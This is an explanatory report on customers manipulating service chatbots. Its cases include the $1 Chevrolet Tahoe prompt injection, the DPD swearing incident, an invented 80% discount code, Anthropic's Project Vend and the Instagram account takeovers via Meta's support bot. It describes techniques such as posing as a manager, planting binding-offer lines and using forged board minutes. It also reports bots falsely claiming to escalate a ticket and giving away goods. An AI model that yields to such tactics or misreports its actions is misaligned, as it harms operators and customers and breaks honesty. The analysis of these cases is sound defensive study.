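# Manipulating Customer Service Chatbots Through Multi-Turn Conversation

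## What is a customer service chatbot, and what counts as manipulating one?

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window on the company's website or app. Customers ask it about orders, fares, bills and refunds, and some chatbots can also carry out their requests. The operator is the business that deploys the chatbot, and the policy is the operator's set of rules on what the chatbot may say, grant or do. Manipulating a chatbot means deliberately steering it, through what one says to it, towards something the policy does not allow, such as an unapproved discount or access to another customer's account.

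Older chatbots follow a script. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe one that their company, T-Tech, ran for questions about a bank's referral bonuses. Classifiers and text patterns sorted each message into a branch of a fixed dialogue tree, which then looked up a record or returned a prewritten answer. Such a bot makes plenty of mistakes, but persuasion has little effect on it. T-Tech replaced it with a language model that writes its own replies and chooses which records to consult. Companies accept that such models are less predictable because of results like T-Tech's. In a randomised trial, the share of conversations that closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours.

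### The parts of a service chatbot

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, the model has no access to a shop's current returns rules or to yesterday's order, so the rest of the system has to supply them.

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, usually including the policy. It comes before the conversation, and the customer normally can't see it. It can be very simple. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for service chatbots, it instructs the model to "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy" and then lists the rules. Live systems need more. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model receives at Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users: general instructions on role,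 tone and compliance, step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures for human staff, answer templates, descriptions of the available tools, and a scratchpad of what the conversation has established so far.

Companies often keep help pages and product rules outside the system prompt and use retrieval, in which software searches these documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. T-Tech's collection contained about 47,000 tokens in twelve files. A search returned at most seven short extracts by default, and the model could then open a whole document.

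Tools connect the model to other software. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and ordinary code runs the function and returns the result as text. A chatbot that can make tool calls is a service agent. T-Tech's seven tools only read data, so its chatbot can look up a bonus but cannot pay one. Nubank's chatbot can reissue a card or change a payment plan. Some operators restrict the agent tightly. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a production system in which the model may classify a request or ask a question, while surrounding software controls access to evidence and the transfer to a human.

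*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) published both the policy text and the code for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop's exchange function returns an error unless the order exists and has arrived, and the payment method belongs to the account that placed it. The function does not check whether the person in the chat owns that account or has agreed to the exchange; those rules appear only in the system prompt. The airline's policy includes a warning to the model that the cancellation software does not check eligibility. An authorisation check is a test by ordinary software of whether this person may have this action done. Both systems lack one at these points, so the only barrier is how the model handles the text.

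The policy text does have an effect, but its size varies. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on shop tasks. The shop's rules were close to common sense, but the airline's were arbitrary, as real fare rules tend to be, so the model could not guess them.

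### What the model receives at each turn

The last part is the stored conversation. A language model keeps no memory of a chat between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same setup. Both companies also offer to store the transcript so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go into the model, and OpenAI still bills them as input. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, input accounted for 95.9% of the cost of running the service agent, mainly because of the long policy and tool descriptions.

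Count one message from the user together with the chatbot's reply as a turn. The reply in turn *t* is then a draw from a probability distribution:

*p*( replyₜ | system prompt, turn 1, …, turn *t*−1, messageₜ )

The bar means "given". The word "draw" is used because the software usually picks among likely continuations with some randomness, so the same transcript can lead to different replies. In a service agent, the earlier turns and the current turn up to the reply also include retrieved passages, tool calls and their results. The operator writes the first item to the right of the bar. The customer writes part of every other item, and the chatbot's past replies make up much of the rest.

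The formula does not include the customer's actual goal. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests service agents on simulated customers, generates each customer message from a similar expression that does include a goal, but the agent receives only the resulting message. The phrase "all earlier turns" is accurate only until the transcript reaches a length limit. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ChatGPT shortens conversations that have grown too long and prioritizes the newest and most relevant material.

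An ordinary return under the shop policy of Yao and colleagues illustrates the formula. Suppose a customer writes that she wants to return a water bottle and gives the order number. The model receives the policy, the tool descriptions and this one message. The policy requires the model to first identify her by email address or by name and postcode, so it asks for her email address.

In the second turn, she sends only her email address. The transcript already contains the policy, her first message and the chatbot's question, and this context makes an account lookup the obvious next step. The model calls a tool that finds the account, and the software adds the result to the transcript and runs the model again. The model then requests the order details, which show that one bottle was delivered, cost $54.04 and was paid for by card. On the third run, the model writes to the customer, listing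 the item, the refund amount and the card that will receive the refund. It also asks her to confirm, which the policy requires before any change to the database.

In the third turn she answers "yes". This starts a refund only because the model receives the word after all the earlier text, including records she never saw. The model calls the return function, the order's status changes to "return requested", and a final run of the model produces a reply telling her to expect an email with instructions. The three turns have taken six runs, each starting from the top of the policy.

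### Where the information sits

A chatbot's reply may use the customer's email address, the returns policy and the model's command of English, which come from different sources. The model's command of English is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Operators sometimes train the model further, as T-Tech did with 4,270 past support conversations. Whatever remains of those conversations is spread through the weights, and nobody can open it like a file.

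The second place is the text given to the model, everything to the right of the bar. This text includes the system prompt and lasts as long as the software keeps sending it. The third is the company's own databases and document stores, which at T-Tech hold each customer's referral applications, bonus amounts and payment status. Once a tool call copies a record from there into the transcript, later replies can repeat it without another lookup.

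Press reports often call all of this "training data", or blame a bad answer on bad training. *3 Times Customer Chatbots Went Rogue* (Mitchell, 2025), a sponsored trade article, describes false legal advice from New York City's business chatbot as a failing of "untrained AI", though a model without training could not have written a sentence. This loose usage does harm when data leaks, because the right fix depends on where the data came from. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's address, a tool most likely fetched it moments earlier, and the fix is to restrict the tool, since retraining the model would not change what the tool can fetch.

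### Statements, disclosures and actions

An unauthorised response is a statement, disclosure or action that the operator's policy does not allow. For example, the airline policy of Yao and colleagues permits a certificate worth $100 per passenger for a traveller who complains about a cancelled flight, but only if the traveller has silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class seat. If the chatbot promises the $100 to an ordinary member with an uninsured economy ticket, that is an unauthorised statement, even if no certificate is issued. If the chatbot calls the function that issues certificates, that is an unauthorised action, and the airline has given away $100 regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

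A disclosure gives someone information they should not have, such as another passenger's booking or the hidden system prompt. The information can be minor. For example, T-Tech's rules forbid telling a newly invited customer how large a bonus their inviter will get.

A chatbot can claim to take an action that it never takes. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Facebook's support chatbot told a video maker it was escalating his problem and gave him a case number, but no ticket existed. A chatbot's tools limit what it can actually do. With read-only tools, it can promise a refund or reveal a record, but it cannot pay anyone.

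A customer's agreement does not make an action permissible. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, simulated customers confirm only that the details in a draft are correct. The benchmark then separately assesses whether the agent followed restrictions on promises and met its other obligations.

### Manipulation, error and hidden instructions

Chatbots also break policy by mistake, without anyone manipulating them. Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, sent a customer an email with a typo suggesting that $69.50 would now buy 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer asked about the increase, the company's chatbot confirmed the wrong price. Similarly, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistaken advice on bereavement fares. Such errors are common enough that a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the customer manipulated the chatbot. Human assessors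 found at least one error in 9.3% of the conversations they reviewed with T-Tech's new agent, and in 25.9% of those with its scripted predecessor.

Manipulation differs from error in intent, which a transcript does not always reveal. A customer who sincerely but wrongly insists on a refund may write the same words as one who knows better. Pressure alone does not prove manipulation. The video maker sent Facebook's chatbot dozens of messages, but he wanted a real ticket and had no use for the false one. The operator's loss may be the same in either case, but anyone measuring how easily chatbots give in needs to count the two separately.

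Researchers avoid the problem by setting the customer's intent in advance. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) simulate customers who try to exploit a service agent for personal benefit. They count an attack as successful only if the agent performs the specific forbidden action the attacker wanted. An agent fails at its job if it tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket and enters the wrong details, but the attack doesn't count as successful because the attacker gains nothing.

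Instructions hidden in documents or emails are a different problem, because the person who wrote them does not have to be in the conversation, and the customer may be the victim. A chatbot that summarises an incoming email receives its text in the same input as everything else, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference. OpenAI's answer is to rank the operator's messages above the customer's and to give tool results and quoted text no authority by default.

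From here on, "prompt injection" means text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no right to instruct it. OWASP, a software security organisation, defines it more broadly. According to SC Media, it counts any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which would include nearly everything a manipulative customer does. The narrower definition covers a customer who poses as the operator, but not one who falsely claims to have bought travel insurance. The second customer is lying about a fact, not issuing an illegitimate command, and customers are entitled to state facts and make requests. Anthropic counts users as well as operators among the "principals" on whose behalf Claude should act. Ranking instructions does not expose the customer's lie, though checking the booking record might.

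### Why several turns differ from one message

Some attacks need only a single message. In August 2025, one short message made Lenovo's chatbot expose session cookies, the credentials that keep a person logged in. The attacker has to get such a message right before sending it, and a filter might recognise it because the whole attack is in one place.

A customer can adapt over several turns. Refusals often include a reason, from which the customer can learn which rule blocked the request. Nakash and colleagues' simulated attacker adjusts its wording to each reply for this purpose. A customer can also spread the manipulation across messages. A false premise in one message and a routine request two messages later may break no rule separately, so a filter that inspects single messages can miss their combined effect.

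Repetition also makes a breach more likely. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of breaking policy, ten replies would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one breach. Ten separate chats with one message each would carry the same risk, but in a long conversation each turn also depends on the earlier ones. If the chatbot makes a concession in turn 3, the model receives it in turn 4 as something already granted. Refusals also stay in the transcript and may make the next refusal more likely, which is one reason an attacker might prefer to start a new chat. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking instructions, but the company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" those rules.

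## What have customers talked chatbots into saying or promising?

The best-known case took only two turns. In December 2023, the website chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, agreed to sell a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar. Some later cases involved much longer conversations, including one in which a small British shop's chatbot reportedly offered 80% off. The dealership and the shop lost little because their chatbots could make promises but could not carry them out. A shop at Anthropic's office lost goods and money because the AI model running it also set the prices.

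### The Chevrolet dealership

The Watsonville chatbot answered shoppers' questions about cars and service appointments. Fullpath, which sells software to dealerships, had built it on OpenAI's ChatGPT and estimated that several hundred dealers were using it. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars when he noticed the ChatGPT label. To find out how general the chatbot was, he asked it to write some code, and it did. White posted screenshots, someone copied them to X, and other people came to the site to see what else the chatbot would do.

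One of them, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, and the chatbot added a weekend at a resort and a car cover with his initials on it. Chris Bakke, an engineer at X, got a much lower price with two messages. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* shows that the first told the chatbot how to deal with customers and gave it a line declaring every offer legally binding. The second offered a dollar for the Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and repeated the line Bakke had written. Both men used prompt injection in the narrow sense.

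Business Insider noted that the deal was not legally binding, and nobody has reported that Bakke received a car. Fullpath quickly shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site.

The evidence for the promise is a set of screenshots. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted over 3,000 attempts to hack the chat that weekend and said the chatbot had "thwarted every attempt". The screenshots seem to contradict this, unless Fullpath meant only attempts to steal data. The Autopian's reporters could not reproduce the behaviour, but they tested about a day after the first posts, when Fullpath had largely locked the chatbot down. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, did not dispute the screenshots when he spoke to Business Insider, but said that failed attempts far outnumbered them. The screenshots are therefore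 probably genuine, though no outsider has published the logs behind them.

### The DPD chatbot

A month later, the parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment, but this customer had started out wanting help finding a missing parcel. He was Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London. According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, the chatbot had no information about the parcel and could not pass him to a human or give him a call-centre number.

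Beauchamp then asked for a joke, and the chatbot told one. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it next wrote, at his request, a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD that could not track parcels. It also called its owner the worst delivery firm in the world. It told him it was not allowed to swear, but swore anyway when he asked it to. Beauchamp used hardly any persuasion, as the chatbot simply met one off-topic request after another. He said he spent an entertaining ten minutes but came no closer to finding the parcel.

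DPD confirmed the episode, so the evidence is stronger than for the Tahoe. The company said in a statement quoted in the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* that its chat had used an AI element successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It disabled the AI element immediately, and the chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday. DPD did not explain what the update had changed. The update may have removed a restriction that would normally have blocked such requests, in which case Beauchamp's questions exposed an existing fault.

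### The British shop and the 80% discount

On 6 February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for advice on the Reddit forum r/LegalAdviceUK. The business's website had a chatbot that helped customers find their way around, registered orders and collected contact details. It was meant to answer questions between 6 pm and 9 am, when the owner was away, and had done this well for more than six months.

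The owner wrote that one customer then spent an hour talking to the chatbot. *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, quotes the post in translation. The customer first got the chatbot to show how good it was at arithmetic and percentages, then asked about percentage discounts on a theoretical order and pretended to be impressed by the answers. The chatbot produced a promotional code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

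The code was made up, and the checkout rejected it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary by Hinojosa published at Syracuse University, gives a second account. The customer still paid a deposit on a large order and entered the code in the comments field, asking for the discount. The owner found the order, saw that honouring the discount would cost thousands of pounds and wrote to cancel the order. The customer threatened to sue. The owner later reported having refunded the money.

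The post's title puts the order at over £8,000. If that was the full price, the first discount would have reduced it to £6,000 and the second to £1,600, which is £6,400 below full price. If £8,000 was the price after an 80% discount, the full price would have been £40,000. The owner's mention of losing "thousands" fits the first reading better, but neither account makes clear which is correct.

If the story is accurate, it is possible that no single step before the code looked like a request for money. A customer may ask what 25% off a basket would come to, and no sensible rule would forbid a correct answer. Only a few words separate calculating a discount from granting one, and the model may give those words little weight. A filter that checked messages one at a time would have had little to catch until the chatbot wrote out the code.

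The customer could not influence the checkout in the same way. A shop's checkout normally accepts only codes that the shop has created, so a code that a language model makes up has no effect there. The checkout worked as an authorisation check, whether or not the owner thought of it as one. The comments field had no such check because it is free text for a person to read. The customer used it to tell the owner about the chatbot's promise, which then became an argument in their dispute. A later section covers whether such a promise can legally bind a seller.

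Most of this rests on one anonymous person's word. The accounts by dev.ua and Hinojosa both derive from the Reddit post, so their agreement does not corroborate it. They do not identify the shop, the chatbot's supplier or the model behind it, and they include no transcript. Without one, nobody can count the turns or tell whether the customer asked for the code or the chatbot offered it unprompted. The customer's side is also missing. The owner was in a dispute and seeking legal advice, which gave them a reason to describe the customer as a trickster. The claim that the customer only pretended to be impressed is a guess about what the customer was thinking, and the owner's view that the chatbot raised the discount to impress the customer is also a guess.

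It is also unclear what instructions the chatbot had been given. The owner wrote that a chatbot should not make financial decisions, but the model receives that rule only if someone puts it in the system prompt. If the prompt did not mention discounts, the chatbot did not disobey any instruction, and the right remedy would start with adding the rule to the prompt.

An honest customer can get a surprising offer too. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a June 2026 case at a BMW dealership in Toronto. Zack Giacomelli asked whether the dealership would buy back his car, and its chatbot, Quinn, offered $27,162.79. He tried $28,000, and Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable. Moments later a human salesperson called to revoke the offer. The dealership eventually honoured the first figure, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors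 Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Giacomelli was haggling in the ordinary way and had no reason to think he was dealing with a machine. The British customer may have begun the same way, though putting a rejected code into the comments of an £8,000 order suggests they knew the discount was doubtful.

### Project Vend

Much better records exist for a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the company let its own model run for about a month in 2025 to see how well it could manage. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports the failures in some detail. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, handled the physical work. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices on a self-checkout and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Its system prompt included an instruction to make a profit.

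Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but was much easier to persuade on price. Employees talked it into providing numerous discount codes, and it then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee eventually asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

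Some of the shop's losses came from Claudius's poor business decisions rather than persuasion, and would have happened even with honest customers. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost without researching what they were worth.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Anthropic then made several changes at once. It moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave Claudius better tools and instructions, and added a second model, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After Cash's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full value of the sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of all such requests. Weeks with a negative profit margin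 largely disappeared, and Anthropic gives more of the credit to better prompts and to a requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts was not due to greater resistance alone.

Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and its staff tried other tricks. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a particular choice. Claudius accepted this. After a further suggestion, it announced that a human colleague named Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to step in.

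The Wall Street Journal tested both versions in its newsroom in November 2025. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the test in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. The first version kept to its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague then cited a made-up company rule to demand that it stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

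The second version, with Cash in charge, rejected price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine presented a forged company document and forged board minutes purporting to suspend Cash's powers and all profit-making. The two models discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the amount of accumulated conversation had made it easier for the model to lose track of its instructions. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use, so the newsroom results may overstate how easily a commercial chatbot would give in.

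Andon Labs was more confident by June 2026, when its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that within six months the office shop was doing so well that it was getting boring. Fortune journalists tested a newer agent, Vendo, before a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper claiming official approval for a request. This is some evidence of progress in resisting false documents, but weaker evidence of progress in resisting requests for discounts, because Petersson attributed the refusal to the goods being illegal, and the original Claudius had also refused sensitive orders.

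### Turns, money and motives

| Case | Length | What changed hands | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet, $1 Tahoe | Two turns | Nothing | Amusement |
| DPD | Several requests in about ten minutes | Nothing | Amusement, after a failed request for help |
| British shop | About an hour, turns unknown | A deposit, later refunded | Gain, on the owner's account |
| Project Vend, Anthropic's office | Many conversations, turns unpublished | Discounts and free goods | Mostly amusement and testing |
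| Project Vend, newsroom | More than 140 messages in one exchange | Free goods, loss above $1,000 | Amusement and testing |

Longer conversations did not produce bigger concessions. The most extreme price in the table took two turns, while the Soviet vending machine took perhaps 70, if the 140 messages include the replies. However, these were different models with different instructions, and the chatbot in the two-turn case was also the oldest. In the newsroom, where the model stayed the same, an exchange lasting hours led to a one-day promotion, and a made-up rule presented soon afterwards led to the prices being removed altogether. The earlier conversation may have helped the rule work, but nobody tested whether the rule would have worked on the first day.

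What the software allowed the model to do explains the losses better. Bakke's chatbot could not sell a car, and the code the British chatbot gave out didn't work at checkout. Claudius could change the prices on the self-checkout, so its concessions in the chat lowered what customers paid.

Only the British customer seems to have set out to profit at a stranger's expense. Anthropic's staff took free goods and tried to buy gold bars below the market price, but the shop belonged to their employer, which welcomed the attacks as red-teaming. People who play for fun tend to choose absurd targets and publish the results, while someone after money has reason to ask for less and keep quiet. None of these users got into another person's account, unlike the attackers in the Instagram takeovers of 2026.

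### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

A conversation becomes a public case when someone takes a screenshot and others share it. Bakke's post drew over 20 million views, according to Colombia One. Fraser's discount on a Trax drew far less notice, although at about 7% it was much closer to what a real customer might try for and a salesperson might have agreed to.

Screenshots of refusals rarely spread. In Fullpath's logs, some of which Business Insider's reporter read, people tried for hours to manipulate the chatbot, which often kept its replies to cars. The success rate of the 3,000 attempts can't be calculated, because Fullpath did not say what it counted as an attempt and admitted to no successes. Even an exact rate would describe only the pranksters attracted by the first screenshots, not the tens of thousands of shoppers who, Fullpath said, used its chatbots every day.

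Reporters who tried to repeat the trick elsewhere mostly failed. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes one such attempt on Ford dealers' sites. In another case, a retailer's chatbot was supposed to haggle. Fortune (2024) reported on Nibble, whose software negotiates prices for online shops, so a discount from it is normally within policy. The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) recounts that social media users tried to trick it into an unusually low price. Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui claimed that none succeeded, and the users compared their ordinary discounts instead. Ettedgui was selling the product, so his claim calls for some caution. The refusals reached the press only because a customer's post about his cheap mattress had already drawn attention.

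All this makes chatbots look easier to manipulate than they are, but some successes also stay hidden. A customer who gets 15% off has no reason to post about it, and a company that discovers the loss has good reason to keep it private. Security researchers often report flaws to the company first in return for a reward. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that one researcher earned over $50,000 this way from flaws in customer service chatbots. The public cases therefore probably exaggerate how often a single attempt succeeds, but the total number of successes could be higher or lower than they suggest.

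Retellings also exaggerate these stories. Mitchell's trade article on chatbots that "went rogue" claims that the one-dollar Tahoe deal "was treated as binding", which contradicts Business Insider's report from the time. The opening of dev.ua's article says the British customer got £8,000 worth of goods, but the article later reports that the owner cancelled the order and returned the money.

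## Were the Instagram account takeovers of 2026 a case of manipulation?

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts with the help of a support chatbot run by Meta, Instagram's owner. They posed as the accounts' owners, so in a broad sense they manipulated the chatbot, but they seem to have needed hardly any persuasion. Meta's software did not properly check that an email address belonged to the account before sending a password reset link to that address.

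### From launch to breach notice

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook. Meta launched the assistant widely on both services on 19 March 2026 and listed password resets among the tasks it could perform or would soon perform. Help for people who could not log in would start with selected cases in the US and Canada. In the launch announcement, Meta (2026) also presented AI as protection against account theft, and described one takeover that its systems had stopped after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

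The abuse began around 17 April, according to a notice Meta later filed with Maine's attorney general, which Whittaker (2026) described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. It may have started earlier, since The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, that traced the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. The two dates do not necessarily conflict, because people may have discussed the method before anyone used it successfully.

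The takeovers became widely visible on the last weekend of May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages had appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Other reported victims included the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the hacker used the chatbot, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, so the most famous takeover may have happened another way.

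Many of the attackers wanted money. Usernames that are short or common words sell for high prices on underground markets, and the hackers who posted a video of the method claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter of 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026), that it discovered the vulnerability on Sunday 31 May, disabled the recovery tool the same day and cancelled the reset links already sent through it. That was a day before the first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The Decoder's article dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May. Meta's date is more credible because it comes from a formal statement to a law officer, although Meta has an interest in showing that it reacted within hours.

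Meta sent similar notices to Maine and Vermont. It had earlier objected to the word "breach" because nobody had broken into its own systems. It promised the attorneys general it would review similar recovery procedures across its services, but left its other AI support running. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) quotes internal documents in which Meta decided to pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords.

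As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty over the takeovers, though legal claims websites have covered them in articles such as ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*. Meta does not seem to have published a technical account beyond its letters.

### How many accounts

The Maine notice gives a total of 20,225 people. Whittaker wrote that Meta had notified "at least" that many, but Meta calls its count an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool legitimately to get back into their own accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* includes both descriptions. Instagram had warned some users that week, but Meta had not yet sent all the formal notices. In its letter of 5 June, Meta wrote that it intended to notify those affected, and ClaimDepot's *Meta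 Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) gives 19 June as the planned date.

A larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts came out a few days later, from internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw. Attackers got into about 20,000 of these accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 are evidently the same accounts as in the Maine notice, so the two totals are compatible. The title of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) doesn't distinguish the accounts that were affected from those that attackers got into, but the article does.

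Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. In its letter, Meta counts a user as potentially affected only if the tool reset the password, the account had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person probably got in, so the 14,000 may be accounts that met the first condition but not both of the others.

ClaimDepot places all 20,225 people in the United States, which is probably wrong. Meta reported 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, two states that together have about 1% of the US population. That suggests roughly 6,700 people in the country as a whole. This estimate is crude, since thieves looking for valuable usernames do not choose victims evenly across states, but it suggests that most of the victims lived outside the United States.

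### Did two-factor authentication help, and did the fix work?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder's first article reported that the attackers "bypassed" it entirely, and Quartz (2026) also reported a bypass. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said their method had failed against every account with this protection, even though claiming a bypass would have made the method look more powerful. Meta also wrote that attackers who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned the protection on.

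The hackers and Meta had different interests but agreed that the protection worked, so it very probably did. Meta's count adds no evidence for this, because it excludes protected accounts by definition. The confusion may come from the one-time code that the chatbot sent during the reset, which looked like a second factor. The code went to the address the attacker had supplied, so it proved only that the attacker could read mail there.

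It is less clear whether the takeovers stopped. Stone, Meta's spokesman, announced on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. According to The Next Web's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, more users reported losing access on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of these users may have lost their accounts before the fix and only noticed afterwards. Others may have been locked out by Meta's repair, which locked every potentially affected account until its owner passed a security check. The people on Telegram were selling stolen usernames, so they had reason to claim they could still get more.

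A different weakness could also explain the later reports. The CyberSec Guru described a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, that it believed was still unpatched. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) mentions another that used hidden characters to manipulate the AI. That method would be prompt injection if it worked, but the article gives no evidence that anyone used it to take over an account. No published evidence shows that the original method worked after 31 May or rules out that a related one did.

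### A tricked chatbot or a failed check?

Many reports described hackers persuading or tricking a chatbot. Whittaker wrote that they had "repeatedly tricked" it, and Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* said they were "persuading" it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. The Decoder's first article called the case a prompt injection.

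Meta denied that the chatbot was at fault. It wrote to the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path had kept the system from properly matching the address supplied to the one on the account. Some outside observers also blamed the surrounding system. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and criticised Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole recovery process. Malwarebytes called the chatbot a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that has more powers than the person using it and exercises them on that person's behalf. Such a program can do harm without anyone wearing down its resistance if it can't reliably tell whose request it should carry out.

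The attackers' words fit this second explanation better. The request in the video that 404 Media described was short, polite and direct. It cited no invented authority or forged papers, and nobody had spent hours preparing the chatbot for it, the way a reporter had with Anthropic's shopkeeper. The video is only one example, and attackers rarely publish their failures, so some of them may have had to argue. But no public transcript shows the chatbot refusing and then giving in, which would be the clearest sign of persuasion.

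The attackers made a request that Meta had built the tool to receive, and lied only about who owned the account, so this was not prompt injection in the narrow sense either. An honest user who had lost access to an old email address might write almost the same message. Training the model to resist pressure would have helped little, because the message didn't pressure it. The model could have refused everyone who made this request or asked for proof of ownership, but other software would have had to verify that proof.

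Accounts with two-factor authentication provide a rough comparison. The attackers could make the same request about one of these accounts, but they could not get in, whatever they said to the chatbot, because ordinary software required something they did not have. Meta's planned repair is also a change to ordinary software. Before relaunching the tool, Meta will correct the check that compares the address with existing account information.

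Meta's explanation still has a gap. In the video, the attacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address to the account, but Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. If Meta meant the tool to add new addresses, checking them against the old one would have blocked every legitimate request, and the tool should have required some other proof of ownership. If Meta meant it to send links only to known addresses, a single faulty check could fully explain the takeovers. The planned repair suggests that the tool was meant only to send links, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing which functions the chatbot could call.

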